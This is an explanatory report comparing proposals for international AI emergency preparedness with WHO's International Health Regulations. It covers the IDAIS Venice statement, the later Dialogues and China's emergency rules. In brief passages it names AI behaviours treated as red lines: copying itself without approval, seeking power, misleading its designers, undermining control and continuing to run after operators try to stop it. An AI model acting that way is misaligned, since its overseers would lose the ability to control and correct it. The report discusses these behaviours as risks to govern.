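# Proposals for international AI emergency preparedness modeled on global health security

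## What does the global health alert system do?

International AI emergency preparedness means the arrangements by which governments would warn one another about a dangerous event involving artificial intelligence (AI) and respond to it together. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or nearly does so. An AI emergency is a confirmed or suspected AI incident that threatens severe harm across borders and exceeds one state's capacity to respond. Since 2024, scientists, lawyers and think tanks have asked governments to prepare together for such emergencies. Several of them point to the existing rules under which states report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health. Some proposals copy particular rules from that system, while others use only its terms. Readers need some knowledge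 of what the health rules require to tell which proposals do which.

"Global health security" is the shared effort to find and contain outbreaks before they spread from one country to others. According to CDC, the US public health agency, a disease can travel from a remote village to a major city in as little as 36 hours, so a weak clinic in one country puts people in every other country at risk. "Emergency preparedness" is the part of this work done before an emergency: training staff, equipping laboratories, writing response plans, and deciding who calls whom. According to the overview in WHO's *International Health Regulations*, every country must be able to prevent, detect, assess, report and respond to health threats.

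### How SARS changed the rules

The global health alert system is governed by the International Health Regulations (IHR), which are binding on 196 states. Early versions applied only to listed diseases, so they did not cover new ones. The 1969 Regulations listed six diseases, and amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

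Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new disease, spread between countries in 2003. *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), an analysis on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog, attributes the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations largely to that outbreak, which exposed how fast a disease could cross borders and how little law there was for acting on it jointly. PAHO's chronology suggests SARS played a slightly smaller part, because the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body of member states, had already called for a substantial revision in 1995. The outbreak probably hastened a reform that states knew they needed. According to *International Health Regulations (2005)*, from Bahrain's Ministry of Health, the new text was adopted on 23 May 2005 and entered into force on 15 June 2007.

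The revision replaced the short list with a general duty. "Disease" now means any illness that could do people significant harm, whatever its origin, and an "event" includes an occurrence that only creates the potential for disease, so a chemical leak can count. This breadth matters more than any single deadline for anyone designing an alarm for a new technology, because it lets the rules cover threats that their drafters could not identify in advance.

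The Regulations also have an unusual legal form. Once the Assembly adopts them, they bind every member state that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a fixed date, whereas a treaty normally binds a state only after its government ratifies it.

### One outbreak, step by step

Suppose a hospital in a market town admits nine people with severe pneumonia in one week. Two are nurses from its own wards, and the laboratory cannot identify the cause.

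The hospital's part comes from Annex 1, which sets minimum national capacities. Under the text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), each country must be able to detect illness or death above normal levels for that time and place, and immediately report the essential facts to higher health authorities and start preliminary control measures. So the hospital isolates the patients and calls the regional health office. That office checks the report and forwards it to the capital if the event looks urgent, meaning that its impact is serious, or that it is unusual and could easily spread.

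The first deadline measured in hours applies to national officials, who must have the capacity to assess every urgent report within 48 hours. The earlier stages must happen "immediately" but have no numerical deadline, so a hospital without a working laboratory could lose weeks before the 48-hour period begins.

Officials make the assessment using the decision test in Annex 2. Without going through its questions, a state must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio from a wild-type virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, or SARS, however mild the case looks. Officials must always apply the questions to cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, but the answers may not require a notification. They must also apply the questions to any other event of potential international concern, including one of unknown cause.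 In 2024 states added a specific mention of clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which describes the nine patients exactly and the start of COVID-19 fairly well.

The test then comes down to four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual, or did nobody expect it?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
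4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. The annex adds non-binding examples. Infections among health workers suggest a serious impact. So does an event that poses a significant risk even though few or no people have fallen ill yet, which means that officials have to consider what an event could do as well as what it has done. The fourth question concerns the reaction of other governments more than the disease itself, and the answer is yes if similar events have led to trade bans in the past.

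Officials in the market town can quickly answer yes to two of the questions, because nurses are sick and the cause is unknown. They do not need to identify the pathogen or prove that it will spread internationally before notifying WHO. If only one answer had been yes, they could have waited and reassessed as facts came in, but Article 8 says that they should keep WHO advised in the meantime. Before the 2024 amendments, it said only that they "may" do so.

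Under Annex 2, a state that answers yes to two of the test's four questions must notify WHO. CDC describes two yeses as the condition for WHO to declare an international emergency, but a declaration is a separate decision, made by WHO rather than the state, and the bar for it is much higher. The test is useful mostly because it gets information to WHO well before anyone is ready to make that decision.

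#### The call to WHO

Under Article 6, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. It does so through its national focal point, an office in each country that WHO must be able to reach at all times. WHO keeps its own contact points, which must also be reachable at all times, and both sides confirm their contact details every year. After the first notice, the state must keep sending the information it has, such as laboratory results, case and death counts, and the control measures in use, and it must report when it needs help.

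The two national deadlines, of 48 and 24 hours, add up to three days, which is fast for governments. But according to the CDC, a disease can reach a major city in half that time, 36 hours, so the deadlines may still be too slow.

A health ministry has reason to keep an outbreak quiet, since the news can hurt the country's tourism and exports. The International Health Regulations (IHR) address this partly through confidentiality. Under Article 11, WHO uses a state's notification to verify, assess and assist, and does not make it generally available to other states until one of several conditions is met, such as a declared emergency, confirmed international spread, or evidence that the state lacks the capacity to stop the disease. WHO must still pass on, in confidence, what other states need to protect themselves, so a government that distrusts its neighbours may not find the arrangement very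 reassuring.

#### If the government says nothing

Suppose instead that the ministry withholds the report, and WHO learns of the sick nurses from a local newspaper. Article 9 allows WHO to use such unofficial sources, but it must first assess the newspaper's account and ask the government concerned to verify it. Article 10 then gives that government 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request, and to hand over whatever information it has on the event. Another state that finds an imported case should also, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours, even though the outbreak is in another country.

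WHO must also offer to help assess the risk, but it has no right to send a team in uninvited. If the government declines the offer, WHO should share what it knows with other states when the risk is large enough to justify it. States also strengthened this rule in 2024 by changing "may" to "should". The rule makes concealment harder, and a government that expects the news to get out anyway has less to gain from delay, though that may not be enough to persuade every government.

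#### The declaration and the advice that follows

WHO's Director-General decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Article 1 defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

Under Article 12, the Director-General first consults the state where the outbreak is happening. If the two agree that it is a PHEIC, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General also asks the committee whether the outbreak is a PHEIC. At least one committee member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. That state may put its case to the committee but may not seek to postpone the meeting in order to do so. The committee only advises;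 the Director-General makes the decision, and the affected state cannot veto it.

The declaration comes with temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at exits, tracing contacts or isolating patients. They expire automatically after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. Under the IHR, they are non-binding advice. Article 43 lets states go further than WHO recommends if their measures are based on science and are no more restrictive than the reasonable alternatives. A state that turns travellers away without WHO's recommendation must explain its reasons within 48 hours. If WHO finds a measure unjustified, it may ask the state to reconsider, and the state must review the measure within three months, taking WHO's advice into account. Völkerrechtsblog says states must revise or remove such a measure, but Article 43 does not require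 this.

### What states changed in 2024

COVID-19 left many governments dissatisfied with the Regulations, and states proposed more than 300 amendments. The Assembly adopted a much smaller set on 1 June 2024, which entered into force on 19 September 2025.

The best-known change is a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It is a PHEIC with a communicable disease as its cause, and it has to meet four further conditions:

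- the disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds what health systems there can handle, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it calls for rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action across whole governments and societies.

The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency by the same route as an ordinary PHEIC. States rejected a proposal for a lower level, an "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC but still need recommendations from WHO, so the lowest public alert is still a full emergency. That decision is relevant to proposals for graded AI warnings.

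Other amendments require each country to name a national authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules, and direct WHO to work on fair access to vaccines and other health products during an emergency. They also create a mechanism to coordinate financing, but not the new fund that developing countries had asked for.

Amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every state that doesn't opt out, so they take effect quickly but can leave states under different versions of the rules. WHO counts 182 of the 196 parties as bound by the 2024 amendments. Eleven states rejected them, including the United States, Germany, Canada and Brazil. Seven did so because they need parliamentary approval first, and they may still join. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had a longer timetable, which ran until 19 September 2026.

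### Ebola in May 2026

On 17 May 2026 the Director-General declared a PHEIC over Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasons. By 16 May, the Congolese province of Ituri had reported eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two apparently unlinked travellers from the Congo had tested positive within 24 hours of each other in Kampala, Uganda's capital. There was no approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus. The Director-General judged the event extraordinary and noted that the disease had already spread internationally, but found that the event did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency.

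The declaration came within two days of the first Kampala case. In remarks that WHO (2026) published on 20 May, the Director-General said it was the first time anyone in his position had declared a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee. Article 12 permits this when the affected states agree, and he had consulted both health ministers. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. WHO issued the recommendations three days later in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). It asked the two affected countries to report cases to WHO daily, monitor each contact for 21 days and screen travellers on departure. It did not recommend that other states stop flights or refuse entry.

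Within days, the United States, which has broken with WHO, barred travellers from the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of those countries for ninety days.

The outbreak kept growing. WHO's outbreak bulletin *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) put the Congolese total at 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August, including 2,786 deaths. A later bulletin reported 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. The committee met again in August and November, and the emergency continued each time.

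The alert system is in use, and its legal steps can be completed within days. It is harder to say how much the alert achieved, because the numbers cannot show what would have happened without it. They do show that the alert came late in the outbreak, since WHO already suspected in May that the outbreak was much larger than reported. The deadline starts only with a national assessment, so it does not help with cases that nobody has found.

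### What the system lacks

The International Health Regulations bind states and apply to companies only through their governments. A government must take all practicable measures to make airlines and shipping lines comply, and it is responsible for the result. Private laboratories do not have to report to WHO. This gap is tolerable in public health because the first person to see an outbreak is often a clinician whose reports already feed into a national system. The gap is probably larger for AI, because the company that built a system will often be the first to see it go wrong.

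The Regulations impose no sanctions, such as fines or loss of rights, on a state that reports late or ignores the recommendations. States negotiate disputes, and arbitration is compulsory only between states that have both accepted it. In the 2024 talks, the United States and the European Union wanted a stronger way to check compliance, but states agreed instead to a committee of all the parties with a mandate to be facilitative, consultative and "non-punitive".

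The minimum capacity requirements are also loosely enforced. States had five years to build the capacities and could obtain extensions of up to four more. According to CDC, states must assess themselves every year, but the Joint External Evaluation, in which foreign experts score a country in 19 technical areas, is voluntary. A government that would score badly can therefore decline to take part. Countries had completed 115 of these evaluations by April 2022, a respectable number for a voluntary process.

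The alert system has an effect even though it is non-binding. Völkerrechtsblog points to research on COVID-19 that found governments routinely cited the PHEIC in emergency decrees, and courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful. A declaration gives officials a public reason to act, but it does much less to constrain a government that has decided to do something else, as the travel bans in May showed.

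### The seven parts of the health model

The system has seven parts, and a proposal for AI can borrow any of them without the others. For instance, a proposal might copy the emergency declaration but leave out the duty to notify, which supplies the Director-General with facts. The table lists each part, its source in the IHR, and the question it raises for an AI proposal.

| Part | In the IHR | Question for an AI proposal |
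|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | Article 6: the state tells WHO within 24 hours of its assessment | Who must report, to whom, and how fast? |
| Common test for what to notify | Annex 2: the always-notify list, then two yeses out of four | Would officials in two countries reach the same answer about the same event? |
| Contact points | Article 4: offices on both sides that answer at all times | Who picks up the telephone at night? |
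| Use of unofficial reports | Articles 9 and 10: WHO may follow up such a report, and the state has 24 hours to reply | Can anyone act on a leak or an outside researcher's warning? |
| Emergency declaration | Article 12: the Director-General decides after consultation and expert advice | Who decides, and can the state concerned block it? |
| Response recommendations | Article 15: non-binding advice that expires after three months unless extended | What should governments and developers do next, and must they do it? |
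| Minimum national capacities | Articles 5 and 13, with Annex 1 | What must each country be able to do beforehand, and who checks? |

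## What did the 2024 Venice statement ask governments to do?

In September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice and asked governments to make international "emergency preparedness" agreements for AI. Their statement is short and leaves most of the design to others, but it lists several parts of a warning system, including incident reporting and a shared contingency plan. Prominent people from both China and the West signed it.

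### Who signed

The meeting was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of conferences at which senior scientists draft joint statements about the risks of advanced AI. Four people convened the series in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

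The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the Dialogues. According to IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, it takes no money from corporate AI labs. At the time of the Venice meeting, it was still a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) reports that it had become independent by May 2025. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, co-hosted the Venice meeting.

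The Dialogues' page lists 33 people as signatories of the Venice statement. They include all four convenors, Geoffrey Hinton (another Turing Award winner), the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance. Some signatories worked in or near the bodies that would have to carry out the plan. Kwok-Yan Lam ran Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and Ong Chen Hui was a senior official at the country's digital regulator. Others worked for AI developers, such as Sam Bowman at Anthropic in the United States and Tang Jie at Zhipu AI in China. Six of the 33 came from the Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI or the Berggruen Institute, so there were slightly fewer than 33 outside endorsements. No state or company signed the statement, which is not binding.

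### From red lines to emergencies

Six months earlier, the second Dialogue had produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting in Beijing. The scientists there agreed on a first list of things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
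- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to do any of these things.

A list of red lines helps only if someone notices when a system crosses one and knows what to do next. The Venice meeting focused on how to enforce the red lines, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The scientists drafted their statement in the first half of the event and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state.

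The Venice statement repeated two requests from the earlier Beijing statement: that governments register powerful models, and that access to markets depend on meeting global standards. It added incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. A tripwire is a condition agreed in advance, such as a measured capability, that obliges a developer or state to act.

The scientists in Venice were not the first to suggest these additions. The 2023 interim report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI had already listed incident reporting and emergency coordination among the functions of global AI governance. One member of that body, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also signed the Venice statement, but this is only weak evidence that the scientists took the idea from the UN.

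### The plan in order

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks each state, as an initial step, to set up an AI safety authority to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its jurisdiction. These authorities would then work together on a global contingency plan for severe incidents.

The signatories also want an international body to bring the authorities together. At first it would host discussion, help countries develop and audit their AI safety regulations, and make sure states adopt a minimum set of preparedness measures. Over time it could set standards and verify that states enforce them at home. The signatories call this body a "critical initial coordination mechanism" and expect states to go further eventually.

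The statement also asks for an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks", which goes much further than its other requests. Unlike a contact authority or an emergency plan, this regime would stop developers from building certain models. The International Health Regulations (IHR) do not lead up to a ban of this kind. A government that would happily join a warning network may hesitate if the same document describes the network as the first step towards forbidding certain models.

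The signatories ask states to agree on preparations "regardless of their development timescale". Governments disagree about when dangerous AI might arrive, and some doubt that it will. They can prepare without settling this, because an authority and a plan cost little compared with the harm they are meant to limit and can go unused for years. The same argument would be much weaker for the final regime, which could impose burdens straight away.

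### The emergency measures

Under the heading "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions", the scientists list five measures and suggest market access as an incentive. They don't define the measures, so readers have to infer what they mean, partly from the Beijing text and other passages of the Venice text.

The Venice statement asked for model registration, which would require developers to tell their government which powerful models they are training or running. Under the fuller version in the Beijing statement, governments should register models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability, so that they can see the most advanced AI within their borders and have ways to stop a dangerous model from spreading. In an emergency, an official who hears that a certain model is attacking hospitals could use the register to quickly look up who built it and whom to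 call.

**Disclosure.** The statement doesn't list what developers must disclose, or whether the information goes to the national authority, to other states or to the public. The disclosures could plausibly include results of tests for dangerous capabilities. In a separate passage, the signatories say that outside auditors should have enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims.

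The Venice statement comes closest to explaining tripwires in a passage on "early-warning thresholds", which are levels of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to doing so. Suppose the red line is a model copying itself without approval, and a test measures how much of the work of copying itself to another server the model can do without help. The threshold would be set below the red line, at the point where the model can do enough of the steps to worry people. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but above it states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, before training or release continues.

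A tripwire produces a warning before any incident happens, which is useful for a technology that developers can test in advance. But the warning depends heavily on the tests, and the signatories concede that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model.

The 2024 Venice statement says that experts and AI safety authorities should establish incident reporting. It doesn't specify who should report, to whom, or whether to include near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but were stopped or failed). Elsewhere, it mentions "centralized AI incident tracking databases" as a tool for monitoring systems after release. Such a database would help researchers find patterns over months. An urgent warning has to reach an official who can act immediately, which requires a different design, with named recipients and deadlines.

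The statement's introduction calls for one global contingency plan, but the later section refers to plans in the plural, perhaps because each authority would have its own. The statement does not specify their contents. A reader would expect them to cover at least who calls whom, who can order a developer to shut a model down, and what other countries should do in the meantime. The only concrete emergency action in the statement is technical and appears under safety assurance. Automatic checks could safely shut down a model if someone runs it outside the conditions for which its developer showed it to be safe.

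The statement divides up this work oddly. A summary near the beginning has the national authorities commit to all five measures. The longer passage gives the international body the job of ensuring a minimum set that includes registration, disclosure and tripwires, but leaves incident reporting and contingency plans to "experts and safety authorities". The word "including" may mean that the minimum set is open to additions. Still, the body has no clear duty to secure incident reporting or contingency plans, the two measures that would matter most during an actual emergency. This may just be loose drafting, but anyone turning the statement into an agreement would have to fix it.

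The Venice statement suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards, as one example of how states might enforce the rules on one another. The earlier Beijing version was firmer, saying that access "should" depend on a country's regulations passing an international audit. The incentive could be strong, since a developer whose home government refused the standards would lose customers abroad. It would work less well against models that anyone can download for free, and it would need several large markets to take part.

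Excluding countries from foreign markets for failing to meet the safety standards could also discourage governments from reporting AI incidents, since a report might reveal that failure. Fear of lost trade can lead governments to hide disease outbreaks in the same way. The signatories attach the penalty to the safety standards rather than to reporting, which helps somewhat, but a working agreement would probably have to promise that a prompt report cannot by itself trigger the penalty.

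The statement's other two processes are less about emergencies. A Safety Assurance Framework would require developers to present a high-confidence safety case before deploying models above specified capability thresholds, with independent audits and monitoring after release. A programme of independent research would develop ways for states to verify safety claims by developers and, potentially, by other states.

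### How much comes from the health model?

The archived text of the Venice statement mentions neither WHO nor the IHR. Its only reference to medicine is the suggestion that AI engineers should have a duty to protect the public similar to that of doctors and lawyers. The Beijing statement doesn't mention the health system either. Its historical comparison is with the Cold War, when scientists and governments worked together to avert nuclear catastrophe.

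In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels describes the Venice meeting in the same terms. He compares the Dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from East and West and influenced several arms control treaties. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute and edits *Noema*, which published the piece, so he had some knowledge of what the hosts intended. On this evidence, the scientists did not claim a likeness to the health rules, though later readers can find one in the statement.

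The likeness is also partial, since only three of the health model's seven parts have some counterpart in the statement. Incident reporting corresponds loosely to the duty to notify, the global contingency plan to WHO's response recommendations, and the national authorities with their minimum measures to the national capacities that the IHR require. The statement has no common test for deciding which events to report, no contact points that must answer at all times, no procedure for following up a leak, and no emergency declaration. Without these, reports have no designated recipient, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether an event is serious.

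On the other hand, the scientists ask for some things that the IHR lack. WHO cannot close export markets to a country for failing to build laboratories. The IHR also have no close equivalent to tripwires, because a health ministry needs an event to report, whereas a test result could set off a tripwire even if the model has caused no harm. The Venice plan therefore goes further than the IHR on prevention and enforcement, but includes much less on raising the alarm.

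### What the text leaves open

Governments that wanted to act on the statement would have to settle at least these points:

- **Thresholds.** The statement gives no figure for the capability or computing power at which a model must be registered or a tripwire goes off. It doesn't define a "severe" incident, so two authorities could look at the same event and disagree about whether the global plan applies.
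- **Deadlines.** There are none, for reporting an incident, answering another state's question or setting up the authorities.
- **Host.** The international body could be part of the UN, part of another existing organisation, or new. The statement also leaves open which states would belong to it.
- **Powers.** The body is supposed to "ensure" that states adopt the minimum measures, but the text doesn't say whether it could demand information, inspect anything or act when a state refuses.
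- **Funding.** The scientists propose international funds for safety and verification research. They don't say who would pay for the emergency body or for authorities in poorer countries.

The two published versions of the Venice statement differ on the size of the research funds. The archived copy calls for them to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, while the version that Gardels reprinted sets a target of a third. The Beijing statement had also asked for a third, from developers and government funders. The Venice versions also define a safety case differently. One calls for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, and the other for a transparent demonstration that the probability of harm is low. The emergency section is almost word for word the same in both, perhaps because the signatories agreed on it easily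 or because it was general enough that nobody needed to argue about it.

### Is it too vague?

In *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, Al-Sibai wrote that the statement included plenty about what to do but was relatively vague about the risks and how they might come about. She also pointed out that the scientists did not say whether the new bodies would be part of the UN. Still, she thought the recommendations were probably good.

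The complaint about the risks is only partly right, because the statement refers readers to the Beijing red lines, which name particular dangers but don't explain how a system would come to cross a red line. The complaint about the institutions is stronger, and the list above could have been longer. A minister who agreed with the whole statement would still not know what to tell officials to do next, beyond setting up an AI safety authority.

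The statement was arguably right to leave out funding, deadlines and a host organisation. Scientists have no power to allocate money or choose a host, and any deadlines they wrote would have been guesses at what governments could manage. A specific proposal also gives each signatory more to object to. For example, some might have refused to sign a text that named the UN, and others a text that left it out. The group could offer evidence that well-placed people in rival countries accept the same basic plan, which makes it harder for either government to dismiss the plan as the other side's idea.

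The Venice statement's value depends on whether governments used it. In the organisers' account, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the Dialogues' statements when making policy. This is weak evidence, because he was one of the convenors and named no particular policy. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) cites the Venice statement, and its prominent Chinese signatories, as one sign of a growing consensus in China that the country should prepare for AI emergencies. It also cites a guide to emergency response for generative AI services, which a national standards committee had drafted by December 2024 and issued in September 2025. The draft came so soon after Venice that work on it may well have begun beforehand, so it seems safer to say that the statement fitted what Chinese officials were already moving towards than that it influenced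 them.

Gardels makes a larger claim, that leading scientists from East and West agreed for the first time in Venice on common ground for regulating AI as a global public good. Many of the same people had signed the red lines in Beijing six months before, so the claim is true only if the emphasis is on "as a global public good".

### What the later Dialogues did with the idea

The next Dialogue met in Shanghai in July 2025 and dealt with deception by AI systems. According to the organisers' summary, there is growing evidence that some existing systems have both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The scientists asked governments to require developers to demonstrate safety, the international community to set red lines whose observance others can verify, and researchers to develop systems that are safe by design. They made no request about emergency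 preparedness. The scientists again proposed the international body, now to coordinate standards and verification for the red lines, but the summary mentions no role for it in responding to an incident.

The fifth and latest Dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the topic was how to stop attackers from using AI to cause society-wide harm. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a news page otherwise in Chinese, includes the declaration's full English text. The signatories expected non-state actors with very little capacity of their own to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and said some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged.

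The London scientists were more specific than those in Venice about tripwires. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before deployment and, where warranted, a delayed release. They wanted a "legal compact" to fix these levels because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. Their proposal specifies what a developer has to do when a model reaches the threshold, which the Venice text did not, but it still does not set the levels.

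London's proposals on warning were narrower. The signatories called for governments and industry to share "threat indicators", the technical traces that reveal an AI-enabled attack, so that they can detect and disrupt misuse together. They also called for arrangements between the leading AI jurisdictions, above all the United States and China, and welcomed cooperation with Interpol, the international police organisation. Such a network could warn of a criminal group using a model to break into banks. It is less clear that it would warn of a loss of control, where a system acts in ways its developer or operator cannot direct or stop, because there may be no outside attacker to trace and the developer would have to report on itself.

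The London statement comes closer to the subject of global health than the Venice statement. The scientists asked governments to invest in detecting and containing AI-enabled biological threats, especially in regions where weak biosecurity puts everyone at risk, and they proposed levels of oversight for AI modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. They still did not propose adapting WHO's alert rules for AI, and they did not repeat the Venice requests for incident reporting, a global contingency plan or an international body of AI safety authorities.

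The Dialogues after Venice did not add detail to the emergency proposal, and IDAIS has still not drafted a contingency plan or even a reporting form. Each Dialogue has its own topic, though, so an omission doesn't mean that the scientists changed their minds.

Hinton and Bengio, two of the best-known Venice signatories, returned to the idea outside the series on 13 October 2026, when they joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in an open letter. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes the letter, which asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. The proposal covers fewer systems than the Venice plan but is more specific about what the body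 would do.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential threat from AI. He may be right about the incidents, but this is a weak argument against a registry, since other developers could learn from engineering failures. A more direct challenge came from Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, who had said a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. If other governments think the same about their own laws, they will see little need for an international body.

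## What must each country be able to do before it can warn the others?

A government can warn others only about an incident it knows of, and with AI it will often depend on the company that built the system to report it. Officials then have to judge how serious the incident is, help contain the damage, and find the right person to call abroad. China, the United States and the European Union each have some arrangements for this, or at least a detailed proposal. Most of these cover only the company's report to its own authorities.

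### How AI entered China's emergency planning

China handles emergencies of all kinds under one statute, the Emergency Response Law, which divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that officials have already used this scheme for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. Their paper is a later version of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, which cited the Venice statement.

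AI entered China's emergency planning in February 2025, when the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. The plan, printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), lists AI security among the things officials must monitor, along with earthquakes, infectious diseases, food safety and unusual movements in finance. It replaced a 2005 version, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that follows Chinese AI policy. Three days after the plan came out, the Politburo held a study session that put AI risks under "public security", beside disaster prevention and cybersecurity. In April, President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

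The plan lists AI among the things officials should watch, along with plant pests and the movement of people. A separate part defines emergencies as natural disasters, accidents, public health events, and "social security" incidents such as terrorism and unrest, but doesn't name AI under any of them. Cybersecurity and data security incidents count as accidents, so an AI incident would probably be covered as one of these. It therefore seems too strong to read the plan, as Zhang and colleagues do, as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a natural disaster.

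The category decides who takes charge. The Party's central cyberspace office coordinates the response to cybersecurity incidents, the National Health Commission handles health emergencies, and the Ministry of Public Security handles social security incidents. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, the health commission would probably lead. If the same model helped someone hack a power company, the cyberspace office or the Ministry of Public Security might lead. A foreign government that wanted to ask about the model would first have to work out which of them to contact.

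Some of the plan's general rules would suit AI well. Officials must immediately report any event that could become major, even if it does not yet meet the criteria for that grade. They should also raise the response level decisively for improbable but very dangerous events. Warnings come in four colours, from blue up to red, so China has the lower levels of public alert that the IHR lack.

### The health version is much more detailed

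Public health emergencies fall under the same framework but also have their own statute, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发公共卫生事件应对法* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The general Emergency Response Law applies to matters the health statutes don't cover.

Hospital staff who find a suspected public health emergency must report it through an online system within two hours, and testing laboratories have the same deadline. For the nine patients in the market town, this would set a two-hour limit at a stage where the IHR only require a report "immediately". The law bars anyone from interfering with a report, and a person whose report turns out to be unfounded bears no legal liability. A hospital that conceals an outbreak can be fined up to 100,000 yuan and, in serious cases, lose its licence.

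AI has no equivalent as firm as this. The closest is the 2025 emergency guide for generative AI services from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. Under the guide, companies should set up a response team, run drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, suspend a service if necessary, and notify regulators of significant incidents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The guide has four severity levels, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the top level.

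The guide covers harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, but not loss of control. A company could follow it fully and be well prepared for a data leak, yet have no procedure for a model that keeps running after its operators try to stop it. Concordia AI believes the guide will still build skills and reporting channels that could later be used for worse incidents. This is plausible, since a response team that has practised suspending a service for one reason can probably do it for another.

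China's binding reporting deadlines come from its cybersecurity rules. Since 1 November 2025, network operators have had to report incidents to regulators within one to four hours, depending on severity, according to Stratfor's *China* (2025). In Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), the regulator defines an incident as something that harms networks, information systems or the data and services on them, and includes software defects among the possible causes. So if an AI model broke into a company's servers, that company would have to report it. It is less clear that the model's developer would have to, unless its own systems were also harmed. A test showing that a model could help design a weapon harms no network, so it probably falls outside the rules.

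Under these rules, regulators may also reduce or waive an operator's liability if it took reasonable precautions and reported in time, according to the law firm Linklaters. Because this is at the regulators' discretion, it is less reliable than the health law's protection for mistaken reports. China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to mention monitoring AI risks but, as Concordia AI points out, the revision created no new duties for developers.

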